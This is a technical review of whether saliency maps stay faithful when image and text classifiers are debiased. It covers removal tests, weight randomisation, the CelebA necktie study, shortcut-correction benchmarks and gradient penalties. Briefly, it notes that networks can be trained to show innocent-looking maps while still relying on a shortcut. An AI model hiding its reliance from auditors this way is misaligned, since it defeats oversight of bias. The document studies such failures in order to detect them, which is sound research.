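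Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably informed the original network too. But that inference is weakest when a debiased network has learned to use the wrong thing.

Suppose the debiased network relies on anglers, but its maps mark fish. ROAR removes the fish from every picture, so the new networks must rely on anglers, and accuracy falls because some people by a lake hold no fish. The maps pass even though they are unfaithful. If the maps instead correctly mark the anglers, ROAR removes the anglers, the new networks learn to recognise fish, and accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful maps fail. Passing ROAR therefore shows that debiased maps mark useful evidence in the data, while failing may mean only that other evidence could replace what they mark.

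Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, object that ROAR measures what information remains for a new network, which can differ from what the original network relied on. The shape of a removed region can also reveal the answer. If ROAR cuts out every fish along its outline, a new network can learn to recognise fish-shaped holes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to the blurriness of maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, the removal test that Bhusal and colleagues used on adversarially trained networks. That bias matters for Grad-CAM because its maps are coarse.

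### Training the network to handle holes

Brocki and Chung keep the deletion test but train the network for it in advance. Their method, Feature Perturbation Augmentation, alters about half of the batches of training images. For ImageNet and Food101, a collection of food photographs, it sets a random share of individual pixels, between 0% and 30%, to zero. Each pixel also has a 1% chance of receiving a blank square up to 10 pixels wide. The positions are random and do not depend on any saliency map, so researchers can use one trained network to test every saliency method. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101.

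One test removes pixels twice, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measures the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means that the map separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly. A signed map gives negative values to evidence against the class, while an unsigned map shows only the size of each value. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture, and its squared version squares the map values before averaging.

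| Map (Food101) | Area, ordinary training | Area, training with random holes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Plain gradient, unsigned | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The signed maps provide good evidence that holes had distorted the ordinary test. Removing evidence *against* a class should raise its score. The score did rise at first in the network trained with holes, but it fell immediately in the ordinary network.

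Even so, the two columns describe different networks, each with its own maps. Signed Integrated Gradients may score almost six times as high because the test became fairer, because training changed what the network uses, or both. Whether the maps appear better or worse after training also depends on the scoring method. When Brocki and Chung removed the most important pixels first, the class score fell more slowly after training on images with holes. The same training could make the maps look worse on Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test, where a fast fall is good. A developer who debiases a network with masked images should expect similar shifts in test scores, even before considering whether its maps are faithful.

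Hesse and colleagues made a smaller alteration and checked how much it changed the network. They divided each picture into 16 patches and fine-tuned existing networks on ImageNet, with one random patch blanked out in half of the pictures. Then, as in the four-cell experiment but with 16 cells, they hid each patch in turn and recorded the drop in the class score. They calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total for each patch. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a change in confidence alone cannot affect it.

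Fine-tuning changed ResNet-50's probability for the true class by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 between the original and fine-tuned networks, and by 0.193 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. The fine-tuned network was therefore similar to the original, but not identical. With the most damaging patch hidden, its accuracy was 53.97%, up from 41.94% before fine-tuning. It had become less dependent on a single patch, and the test measures that kind of dependence.

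In these results, the best general-purpose saliency method reached a rank correlation of only 0.25 on ResNet-50, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, reached 0.797. A modest score for a debiased map could therefore reflect the usual limits of saliency methods on deep networks, so the fairest comparison is with a network of the same design trained without debiasing.

Fine-tuning a debiased network for the test may also change its saliency map if the extra training uses only the prediction loss, since that loss doesn't preserve the map that map supervision produced. Developers could avoid this by including hidden patches in the debiasing training from the start, so that they test and deploy the same network. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with text. It modifies a language model's fine-tuning so that masked words become normal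 input, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

Some newer remedies do not change the network's training. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed patches with realistic content from an image generator, and separates working saliency methods from random rankings more clearly than older tests do. With a blurred photograph, though, the generator would have to produce equally blurred content, and it might put a fish back where the fish had been. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead adds a calibration step, usable with any model, to correct the distortion that missing inputs cause. Calibration takes less computation than retraining, but the calibrated outputs still differ from the original network's.

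It is hard to check whether a test works when nobody knows the right answer. *F-Fidelity* (2024) avoids this problem by adding more and more random error to a saliency method, which produces a series of maps whose correct ranking is known. A test of debiased maps could be checked the same way. If it fails to rank a debiased map above increasingly scrambled copies of it, either the test is too weak for that network or the original map was no better than noise.

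Developers can also train a network to do well on these tests. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds versions of the insertion and deletion scores to the training loss. This may well produce more faithful maps, but a good score on the same test is then weaker evidence of faithfulness. Similarly, a close match with the clean-image map is weak evidence when the network was trained to produce that match.

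### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test leaves the pictures intact and destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. A map that stays the same when the network loses everything it learned cannot explain what the network learned.

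Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result on Inception v3. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once.

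A test's result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights, but its maps on Inception v3 had some of the highest structural similarity to the originals after the weights were randomized, with scores close to those of guided backpropagation. Large blank areas in the maps raise structural similarity, which may explain part of this result.

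Another test used networks retrained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what a fish looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Grad-CAM maps did become more fragmented.

Later work has refined the weight test. Some researchers make its results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each picture, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and treats the result as a complementary check, because other researchers have found shortcomings in tests that randomise from the output downwards.

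If a debiased model's map stayed the same after researchers randomised the model's weights, it would be no evidence about debiasing, because a network that had learned nothing would give the same map. A map that changes passes the test, but passing shows much less than failing does. Map supervision stores the target pattern in the network's weights, so randomising those weights should destroy the pattern whether or not the prediction depends on the highlighted region. For example, a separate heat-map branch could learn to mark fish while the classifier used anglers, and its map would still pass if the researchers randomised the branch too. Sarpong and Commey describe randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

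### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness brings these problems together: the map must predict the effects of interventions (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for those interventions (validity). They write agreement, for each intervention in a stated family, as

$$|\Delta s - \widehat{\Delta s}| \le \xi$$

Here Δs is the observed change in the class score, Δs with a hat is the change the map implies, and ξ is the tolerance. Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual tests, which replace parts of the input with blank or random values, are invalid unless the developers trained the model on such inputs or explicitly regularised it for them.

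Agreement is a stricter test than correlation. To compare the debiased map's values, (3, 2, 1, 2), with changes in probability, we first have to scale them. If we scale them to add up to the total drop of 0.60, the predicted drops are 0.225, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.15. The observed drops were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Only the prediction for the water is within a tolerance of 0.05. The predicted drop for the angler is 0.25 too low.

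A network debiased against blur is hard to test with valid interventions. Zhang and colleagues' multi-level training used whole photographs at many blur widths, so blurring a whole photograph a little more is valid, but this changes all four cells at once and cannot show which one mattered. Hiding or blurring the angler alone would show that, but the training included no photographs with one cell missing or with uneven blur.

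In a real version of the four-cell experiment, the developers would therefore first debias a network on blurred photographs, some with random patches also hidden, and check that its accuracy and maps remained close to those of the network they wanted to study. They would hide patches after blurring, in the same way during training and testing. The patches would need to be considerably wider than the blur, because blur spreads the fish's colours into neighbouring patches.

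They would then hide each patch in a large, unselected set of test photographs and record the drop in the raw score of the class the map explains. Four cells are far too few for a reliable correlation, and even with 16 per picture, the results need averaging over many pictures. The experiment should also hide groups of patches, because hiding them one at a time can miss redundant evidence. If the head and the tail are each enough to identify the fish, hiding either one changes nothing. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses a test of this kind, which removes 100 random groups of input values, each about 5% of the total, and correlates the drops in score with the map's sums over those groups.

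The debiased map should also predict the drops better than a map from another photograph or a bright blob in the centre does. The most informative comparison is with the clean-image map. If that map predicts the debiased network's drops as well as the debiased map does, the network may have come to use the same regions as the ordinary one. If the degraded-image map predicts them better than both, as in the invented example, training has changed the map that users see more than it has changed what the network uses.

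Even close agreement would be evidence only about the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion do not constrain the internal computation behind a score, and that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. A debiased network could therefore recognise a partly hidden fish using a different internal computation from the one it used for the whole photograph.

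## When a model is trained off a shortcut or protected attribute, do its maps follow?

When developers train a network to ignore a necktie or a hospital tag, they want its saliency map to move off that feature, so the original network's map is not a useful target. As the knee X-rays showed, a map can move off the tag while the predictions still depend on the tag, so developers also need to measure that dependence.

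### Neckties and smiles

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, measured both the maps and the predictions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. In some runs the protected attribute was a necktie, which in CelebA is a good clue that the person is a man, and in others it was a hat. They left out some photographs to control how strongly neckties correlated with smiling in the training data. They debiased the model on separate photographs with the same correlation, then tested it on a set balanced so that a necktie gave no information about the smile.

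They measured unfairness with equalised odds, which compares the classifier's errors on people with neckties (1) and without (0):

$$\max\big(|\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0|\big)$$

TPR is the share of smiling people the classifier labels as smiling, and FPR is the share of unsmiling people it labels as smiling. If TPR is 90% for people without neckties and 60% for people with them, and FPR is 5% and 2% respectively, the result is 0.30. A lower value is fairer.

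They drew a rectangle R roughly around the necktie and defined four measures for the maps, including these three. The rectangle relevance fraction (RRF) is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside the rectangle. The average difference in region (ADR) is the average drop per pixel in the rectangle from the original network's map, v, to the debiased network's map, d. The decreased intensity fraction (DIF) is the share of the rectangle's pixels whose score fell.

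$$\mathrm{RRF}=\frac{\sum_{R}p}{\sum_{\text{all}}p},\qquad \mathrm{ADR}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{R}(v-d),\qquad \mathrm{DIF}=\frac{\#\{R:\ d<v\}}{|R|}$$

In a four-cell example, the cells cover the eyes, the mouth, the knot of the necktie and its lower end. The original map is (1, 3, 4, 2) and the debiased map is (2, 5, 1, 2). The rectangle covers the last two cells, so RRF falls from 6/10 to 3/10. ADR is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and DIF is 0.5 because only the knot's score fell. The fourth measure, rectangle difference distribution testing (RDDT), takes the average drop inside the rectangle for each photograph and runs a t-test on these drops. It returns 1 if their mean is above zero with p below 0.01, and 0 otherwise. Since each photograph's drop is its ADR, RDDT adds a significance test to ADR and is not separate evidence.

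### Three ways to debias, and what happened to the maps

The simplest method they tried, threshold adjustment, leaves the network alone and moves the cut-off above which a score counts as "smiling".

In adversarial fine-tuning, the classifier trains against a second network. In one common version, the second network predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's output, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder.

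The third family, called ClArC, came from work on removing artefacts such as watermarks. It looks for the necktie inside the network, where a layer has turned each photograph into a list of numbers a. Comparing photographs with and without neckties gives a direction v, of length 1, along which the two groups differ. A-ClArC then gives every photograph the same amount of "necktie":

$$h(a) = a - v\,(v^\top a) + v\,(v^\top z)$$

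Here z is the average for photographs with neckties. If v is (0, 1) and z is (1, 2), photographs at (3, 0) and (3, 5) both move to (3, 2). The later layers can no longer use neckties to distinguish them, and fine-tuning trains those layers to use the remaining information. RR-ClArC instead adds a loss term, the square of the score's gradient along v. The penalty is 1 for a gradient of (2, 1) and 0 for a gradient of (2, 0).

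Sztukiewicz and colleagues judged the maps both by calculating their measures and by looking at layer-wise relevance propagation maps averaged over 128 photographs, grouped by necktie and smile.

| Method | Necktie area in the averaged maps | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | Much as before | No change |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Modest reduction, same overall pattern | Good on most measures, and one version did remarkably well |
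| A-ClArC | Weaker in all four groups | High ADR and DIF, RRF tended to fall |
| RR-ClArC | Almost blank in three of the four groups | High ADR and DIF, RRF tended to fall |

The researchers reached the same conclusions from the results for hats and for Integrated Gradients maps. The adversarial version that directly optimises equalised odds scored best on that measure. The ClArC methods also improved equalised odds, although they aren't designed for fairness, but they reduced accuracy somewhat.

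The threshold method's unchanged map is correct, because the network computes the same score from the same pixels and the new cut-off applies only afterwards. This limits the paper's conclusion that fairness improves when relevance moves out of the rectangle, and vice versa. A better cut-off can make decisions fairer while the network still uses neckties. If the cut-offs differ between groups, the decision also depends on the necktie through the choice of cut-off, which no map of the score can show.

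The results for the other methods are some evidence that the maps are faithful, because equalised odds is calculated from the predictions and the maps changed in the direction it would suggest. But the averaged maps and the measures give different results for adversarial fine-tuning. The pattern in the averaged maps looks almost unchanged, while Sztukiewicz and colleagues wrote, based on the measures, that fine-tuning for fairness "can significantly shift the model's reasoning process".

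### What the sign does to the measures

Part of the disagreement may come from negative scores. For smiling people with neckties, the original network's averaged map had strong negative relevance at the necktie, meaning the network treated it as evidence against a smile. The formulas keep each score's sign, and the paper describes no step that removes it.

Suppose the original map for such a person is (2, 6, −3, −1) and the debiased map is (2, 5, −1, 0). The necktie's influence has shrunk, but RRF rises from −4/4 = −1 to −1/6 ≈ −0.17 when it should fall. ADR is −1.5 and DIF is 0, so the change is a failure by both measures. With absolute values, RRF would fall from 0.33 to 0.13.

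In layer-wise relevance propagation, the denominator of RRF is the class score, so RRF can take almost any value when that score is close to zero. Positive and negative scores can also cancel inside the rectangle, or between photographs when researchers average the maps. For example, if a method left the necktie counting for a smile in half the photographs and against it in the other half, the averaged map could be blank inside the rectangle.

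ADR and DIF can also mislead when every score is positive. If debiasing halved every score in the map (1, 3, 4, 2), ADR would be 1.5 again and DIF would be 1, even though the necktie's share had not changed. A less confident network could produce this result. RRF would correctly stay at 0.6, so it is the safer measure for maps with only positive scores.

### Why an empty rectangle isn't enough

Even with the arithmetic repaired, less relevance in the rectangle would not prove that the model relies less on the protected attribute. A network that has learned to ignore neckties can still identify men by their jaws, beards or hair. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looked for shortcuts in CelebA classifiers without using gender labels. The internal features it found correlated only weakly with the gender label, yet suppressing them made the classifiers fairer. The method works on small patches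 of the image and, according to the paper, can miss clues spread over the whole face, which a single rectangle would also miss.

A network can also use the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes skin lesion photographs in which a mark tends to appear beside benign lesions. A classifier may learn that the mark suggests a benign lesion and that its absence suggests a malignant one. When the mark is absent, a saliency map has nothing to highlight. The usual remedy lowers the map's scores wherever the mark appears. Adding a penalty on the use of absences gave the highest average accuracy on test sets where the mark was uninformative or indicated malignancy, so the usual remedy had not removed all of the reliance on the mark.

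Sztukiewicz and colleagues could have tested reliance more directly by removing the necktie from each photograph, or adding one, and measuring how much this changed the score before and after debiasing. Equalised odds can't replace this experiment, because people with and without neckties differ in other ways. If editing the necktie no longer changed the score after debiasing, the empty rectangle would correctly indicate that the network doesn't rely on neckties, though the network might still respond to gender.

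### How much of the shortcut is left?

A debiased network's saliency map should omit the shortcut only if the debiasing worked. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), five correction methods often left much of the problem in place.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. For four of their five datasets they used only 1,000 pictures, and the shortcut predicted the label so well that the rarest combinations of the two had eight training pictures and two validation pictures each. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tried to correct it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. P-ClArC uses the same projection as A-ClArC but moves every picture to the average for pictures without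 the shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's answer, asks a teacher whether the true label has changed, and trains on those where it hasn't.

The table gives average percentage accuracy over the four groups, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. In the first three rows, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of training pictures. In the fourth row, the shortcut is uninformative within one class and 98% consistent within the other.

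| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
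| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets in the full study, but it had help from a teacher network trained on unbiased data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

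The watermark row matters most here because it is also a smiling task on CelebA. After correction with RR-ClArC, the method that left almost no saliency in the necktie rectangle, the network was still wrong on about two thirds of its worst group. Some of those errors may come from having so few examples, but the network very probably still uses the watermark, and a faithful map would show it. Delzer and Bender did not measure the corrected networks' maps. Their figures also don't carry over directly to the necktie study, which used a larger, pretrained network.

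Developers also have to find the shortcut before they can correct it, and all the methods except CFKD need labels showing which pictures contain it. Delzer and Bender tried to get those labels from saliency maps with SpRAy, which clusters a network's maps so that each cluster represents one way of reaching an answer. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the 30 pictures that SpRAy put in one of the rare groups belonged there. In the blond hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, and Delzer and Bender could get no usable labels. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they mostly drew the clusters by hand, on data where they already knew the answer.

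The poor labels made the corrections worse. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average on the watermark task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, and on follicles it scored 68.8%, worse than no correction. Yet on the watermark task, another of the 20 best candidates by validation score would have done about as well as the network corrected with true labels. Two validation pictures per rare group, some mislabelled, were too few to identify it. Work on text suggests that choosing the network with the cleanest-looking map instead would be a mistake.

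### Earlier evidence from text classifiers

Reliance is easier to test in text, because a researcher can swap "he" for "she" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The text equivalent of a saliency map scores each word.

In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) asked whether fairer classifiers also have better explanations. They tested five fairness methods on two datasets, one of short biographies labelled with five medical professions, with gender as the protected attribute, and one of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They measured performance with F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms. On the biographies, the ordinary classifier's F1 scores for men and women differed by 2.0 points. Only one fairness method clearly reduced this gap, to 1.0. That method left the faithfulness score at 88.5,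 while agreement with the words people had marked fell from 52.0% to 49.4%. They concluded that fairness and explainability are independent.

Their faithfulness score, however, depends on a separate, larger language model. To compare all the classifiers on the same basis, they gave this model the highlighted words and measured how well it could classify from them. The score therefore shows whether the words are informative, much as the remove-and-retrain test does for pixels, but not whether the debiased classifier used them.

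In a more useful control experiment from the same paper, Brandl and colleagues filtered the training data so that every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. Classifiers trained with most of the fairness methods then scored zero on male nurses, so they still depended on gender. Their maps still marked "she" and "mrs." as evidence for "nurse", correctly showing that debiasing had failed. The one exception, a method that replaced gendered words with neutral ones, scored 61.5 on male nurses. Its maps could not mark gendered words because the texts no longer had any.

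Even if the word scores had shown no reliance on gender, the networks could still have been using it. In the main experiment, Brandl and colleagues trained a new classifier to guess gender from each network's internal representation. It was right 93.2% of the time for the ordinary network and at least 96.0% of the time for four of the five debiased ones. Gender information was therefore still available to these networks, though it may not have affected their output.

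Later work has softened the claim of independence. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) found only partial independence, since debiasing can narrow but does not close the gap between groups in how well explanations match human ones. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) concludes from existing research that fairness and explainability do not automatically improve together.

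### Swapping the words

The fullest test so far is *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which studies hate speech classifiers. For each online comment, Wang and colleagues replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted label. If a comment about Muslims is labeled "toxic" with probability 0.80, and the versions about Christians and Jews get 0.60 and 0.70, the individual unfairness is 0.80 minus their average, 0.65, which is 0.15. They then checked whether comments with high unfairness also had high attribution scores on the group words. This check is close to Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition, with the word swap as the intervention.

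**Can attributions reveal biased predictions?** Some can. These are the correlations between attribution and unfairness for race, on the ordinary BERT classifier and on Qwen3-4B, a larger language model that answered from a prompt:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (mask the word), absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
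| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, so gradient methods give each word a list of scores. Combining those scores by their vector length keeps them from canceling, while taking their mean lets positive and negative scores cancel, as they can inside the necktie rectangle. Wang and colleagues attribute the mean's poor results to the difficulty of getting each word's direction right.

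They call the best methods effective, which is fair for BERT but generous for Qwen3-4B, where a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The figures also average absolute correlations across groups and labels, so a method's score doesn't drop if it points the wrong way for some of them. Still, attributions did better than asking a language model whether its own predictions were biased. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its 4,000 predictions, and those were less unfair on average than the rest.

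Scores on deletion tests did not predict which attribution methods would find bias. DecompX, a method for BERT-like models, did best on those tests for BERT but had a correlation of only 0.40 with unfairness. A map can accurately reflect the effect of masking "Muslims", which removes the group, without reflecting the effect of swapping in another group. For a protected attribute, the effect of the swap is usually what matters.

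A small human study found a similar gap between how easy maps are to interpret and how well they help people judge bias. Annotators used attributions to rate how biased 48 predictions seemed. They found one gradient-based method the easiest to interpret, but their ratings with it correlated at only 0.12 with actual unfairness, compared with 0.43 for absolute occlusion.

**Attributions are not a reliable way to pick the fairest model.** Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and debiased versions of each classifier by their average attribution to group words. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping those words in a validation set and measuring unfairness directly. They suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, which makes scores from two models hard to compare. That is a problem for ADR, DIF and RDDT, which all subtract a debiased network's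 scores from the original network's.

Penalising attributions often reduces bias. Wang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises attribution to group words. With Integrated Gradients on BERT, this reduced the gap between racial groups in the rate of missed toxic comments from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by one point. But the gap in accuracy between the groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version tuned to reduce it.

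The first experiment included some models debiased by other means, such as rebalanced training data, and the best attribution methods still detected their biased predictions. However, Wang and colleagues chose the debiased models with the most unfairness left. Correlations were low mainly where little unfairness remained, as with models trained on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped. Those low correlations are weak evidence against the maps, because there was little unfairness to detect.

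They then repeated the test on BERT classifiers trained with the attribution penalty, where the risk of a misleading map is greater. Occlusion and most of the length-based gradient scores still identified the predictions that changed when the group changed. Attention became much worse at this, especially in classifiers trained to keep attention off the group words, and Integrated Gradients became somewhat worse after training with gradient-based penalties. A developer who checked such a classifier with the same kind of map used to train it could therefore miss bias that occlusion would find.

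## When the map itself is trained, do the model's reasons change?

Debiased-CAM uses map supervision to bring the saliency map closer to a target, and Wang and colleagues used map supervision to reduce attribution to group words in hate speech classifiers. In both cases, the developers want the model's reasons to change along with its map.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argued in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then making the explanations fit what experts know should make the behaviour fit it too. This argument works only if the maps stay faithful while training changes them.

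### The gradient penalty

In Ross and colleagues' method, an expert marks the pixels that should not matter. Write A_d = 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, ŷ_k for the probability the network gives class k, and ŷ_c for the probability of the correct class. The loss for one picture is

$$L = -\log \hat y_c \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

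The first term is the prediction error. The second adds up the squared gradients at the marked pixels, and the third is weight decay on the network's parameters θ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them at relevant ones. A relevant pixel can correctly have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

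Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner. The swatch's shade gives away the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. With a penalty on the swatches, test accuracy rose to roughly 96%, about the same as that design reached on digits without swatches.

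The penalty stops a model from relying on certain features but doesn't determine which features it uses instead. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny coloured pictures that could be classified equally well by checking whether the four corners matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made it use the top row instead, and at intermediate strengths it used a mixture of both.

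They also tried the penalty without an expert. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained another network to avoid those pixels, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the end of the series the networks had begun to use the swatches again in some pictures.

### Three ways to satisfy the penalty

Suppose a linear model scores knee X-rays on three features with weights (1, 2, 0), so f = x₁ + 2x₂. Feature 1 is real evidence of arthritis, feature 2 is a hospital's tag, and feature 3 is the grey tone of that hospital's scanner. Features 2 and 3 carry the same shortcut signal, so x₂ = x₃ in every training image. An engineer who knows only about the tag penalises the squared gradient on feature 2, which is 2² = 4.

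Training can remove the penalty by moving to (1, 0, 0). This stops the model from using the shortcut, but it usually raises the prediction error on the training pictures, where the shortcut helped. Moving to (1, 0, 2) also removes the penalty and leaves every training prediction unchanged.

An arthritic knee from a hospital where the shortcut points the wrong way has features (1, −1, −1), and its correct score is positive. The weights (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both wrongly give −1. If the engineer tests the model by editing only the tag, the features become (1, −1, 1), and the score is −1 before retraining and 3 after. The retrained model passes this test even though it still relies on the hospital.

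The retrained model's gradient map is faithful, since it marks the grey tone. An engineer who checks only whether the map still highlights the tag will miss the model's reliance on that tone. A tone spread over the whole picture is also hard to recognise in a heat map, because the map may look brightest on the bone.

A linear model can't keep using a feature whose gradient is zero, but a deep network can, because a gradient describes only very small changes. The swatches in Decoy MNIST have ten shades during training, 25 grey levels apart. A network's output could be flat around each shade and change sharply between them. Its gradient on the swatch would then be zero in every training picture, even though the network still used the swatch to predict the digit. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that researchers have also trained networks to produce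 innocent-looking maps while leaving their predictions nearly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Debiased-CAM for this purpose.

The map looks equally clean in all three cases, so developers need other tests to tell them apart:

| What training did | Map in the marked region | Effect of editing only that region | Accuracy with every copy of the shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
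| Removed the reliance | Blank | None | High, if enough real evidence remains |
| Moved the reliance elsewhere | Blank | None | Low |
| Changed only the map | Blank | The score changes | Low |

Real networks may do some of each. A Grad-CAM map can also shift away from a shortcut that the model still uses, because each cell of the last feature maps responds to a wide patch of the picture. A cell over the fish can therefore respond to the hands of the angler holding it.

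### Evidence that the reasons can change

Decoy MNIST leaves a network little room to move its reliance elsewhere, because only the swatch carries the shortcut and the marks cover all of it. The remaining danger is that the gradient is small at the training pictures and large nearby. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient within a neighbourhood:

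$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\|<\varepsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|_2$$

Here m marks the irrelevant pixels, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is any change to the marked pixels smaller than ε. This penalty ties the map more closely to the model's behaviour. If the gradient over the marked pixels has length at most δ throughout the neighbourhood, then changing their values by a distance r within it changes the output by at most δr. In the example with ten shades, the penalty would detect the jumps if the neighbourhood reached them.

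Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first two search for a large gradient, one by random sampling and the other by an adversarial attack, but both can miss the largest. The third, Cert-R4, passes ranges of values through the network to calculate an upper limit on the gradient. The table gives average percentage accuracy over groups of test pictures, with worst-group accuracy in brackets.

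| Data (shortcut) | Labels only | Ross penalty | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (swatch) | 63.9 (22.4) | 92.2 (85.4) | 97.0 (94.7) |
| Decoy DERM, skin pictures (planted patch) | 50.3 (48.4) | 68.4 (68.3) | 78.2 (78.1) |
| ISIC, skin lesions (coloured patches) | 82.0 (51.7) | 72.5 (63.0) | 85.4 (71.5) |
| Plant types | 70.8 (52.5) | 74.5 (64.8) | 82.7 (82.3) |

In the two decoy sets, the shortcut gives no information about the label at test time, so these gains are good evidence that the networks learned to rely on it less. A measure other than test accuracy supports the same conclusion. On ImageNet photographs with marked shortcuts, the version with adversarial attacks kept accuracy at 99.1%, while a score comparing the network's sensitivity to changes in relevant and irrelevant regions rose from 48.5 to 68.5.

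The Ross penalty deserves less credit than its results suggest. Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training pictures that came with marks and found that this hardly affected the accuracy of methods that used weight decay, including the Ross penalty. They suspect that weight decay accounted for much of the benefit in earlier studies, or was at least necessary for it. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, and its accuracy collapsed only when they removed all the marks. On ISIC, the Ross penalty seems to have made the network insensitive to relevant and irrelevant regions alike, which would explain why average accuracy fell by almost ten points.

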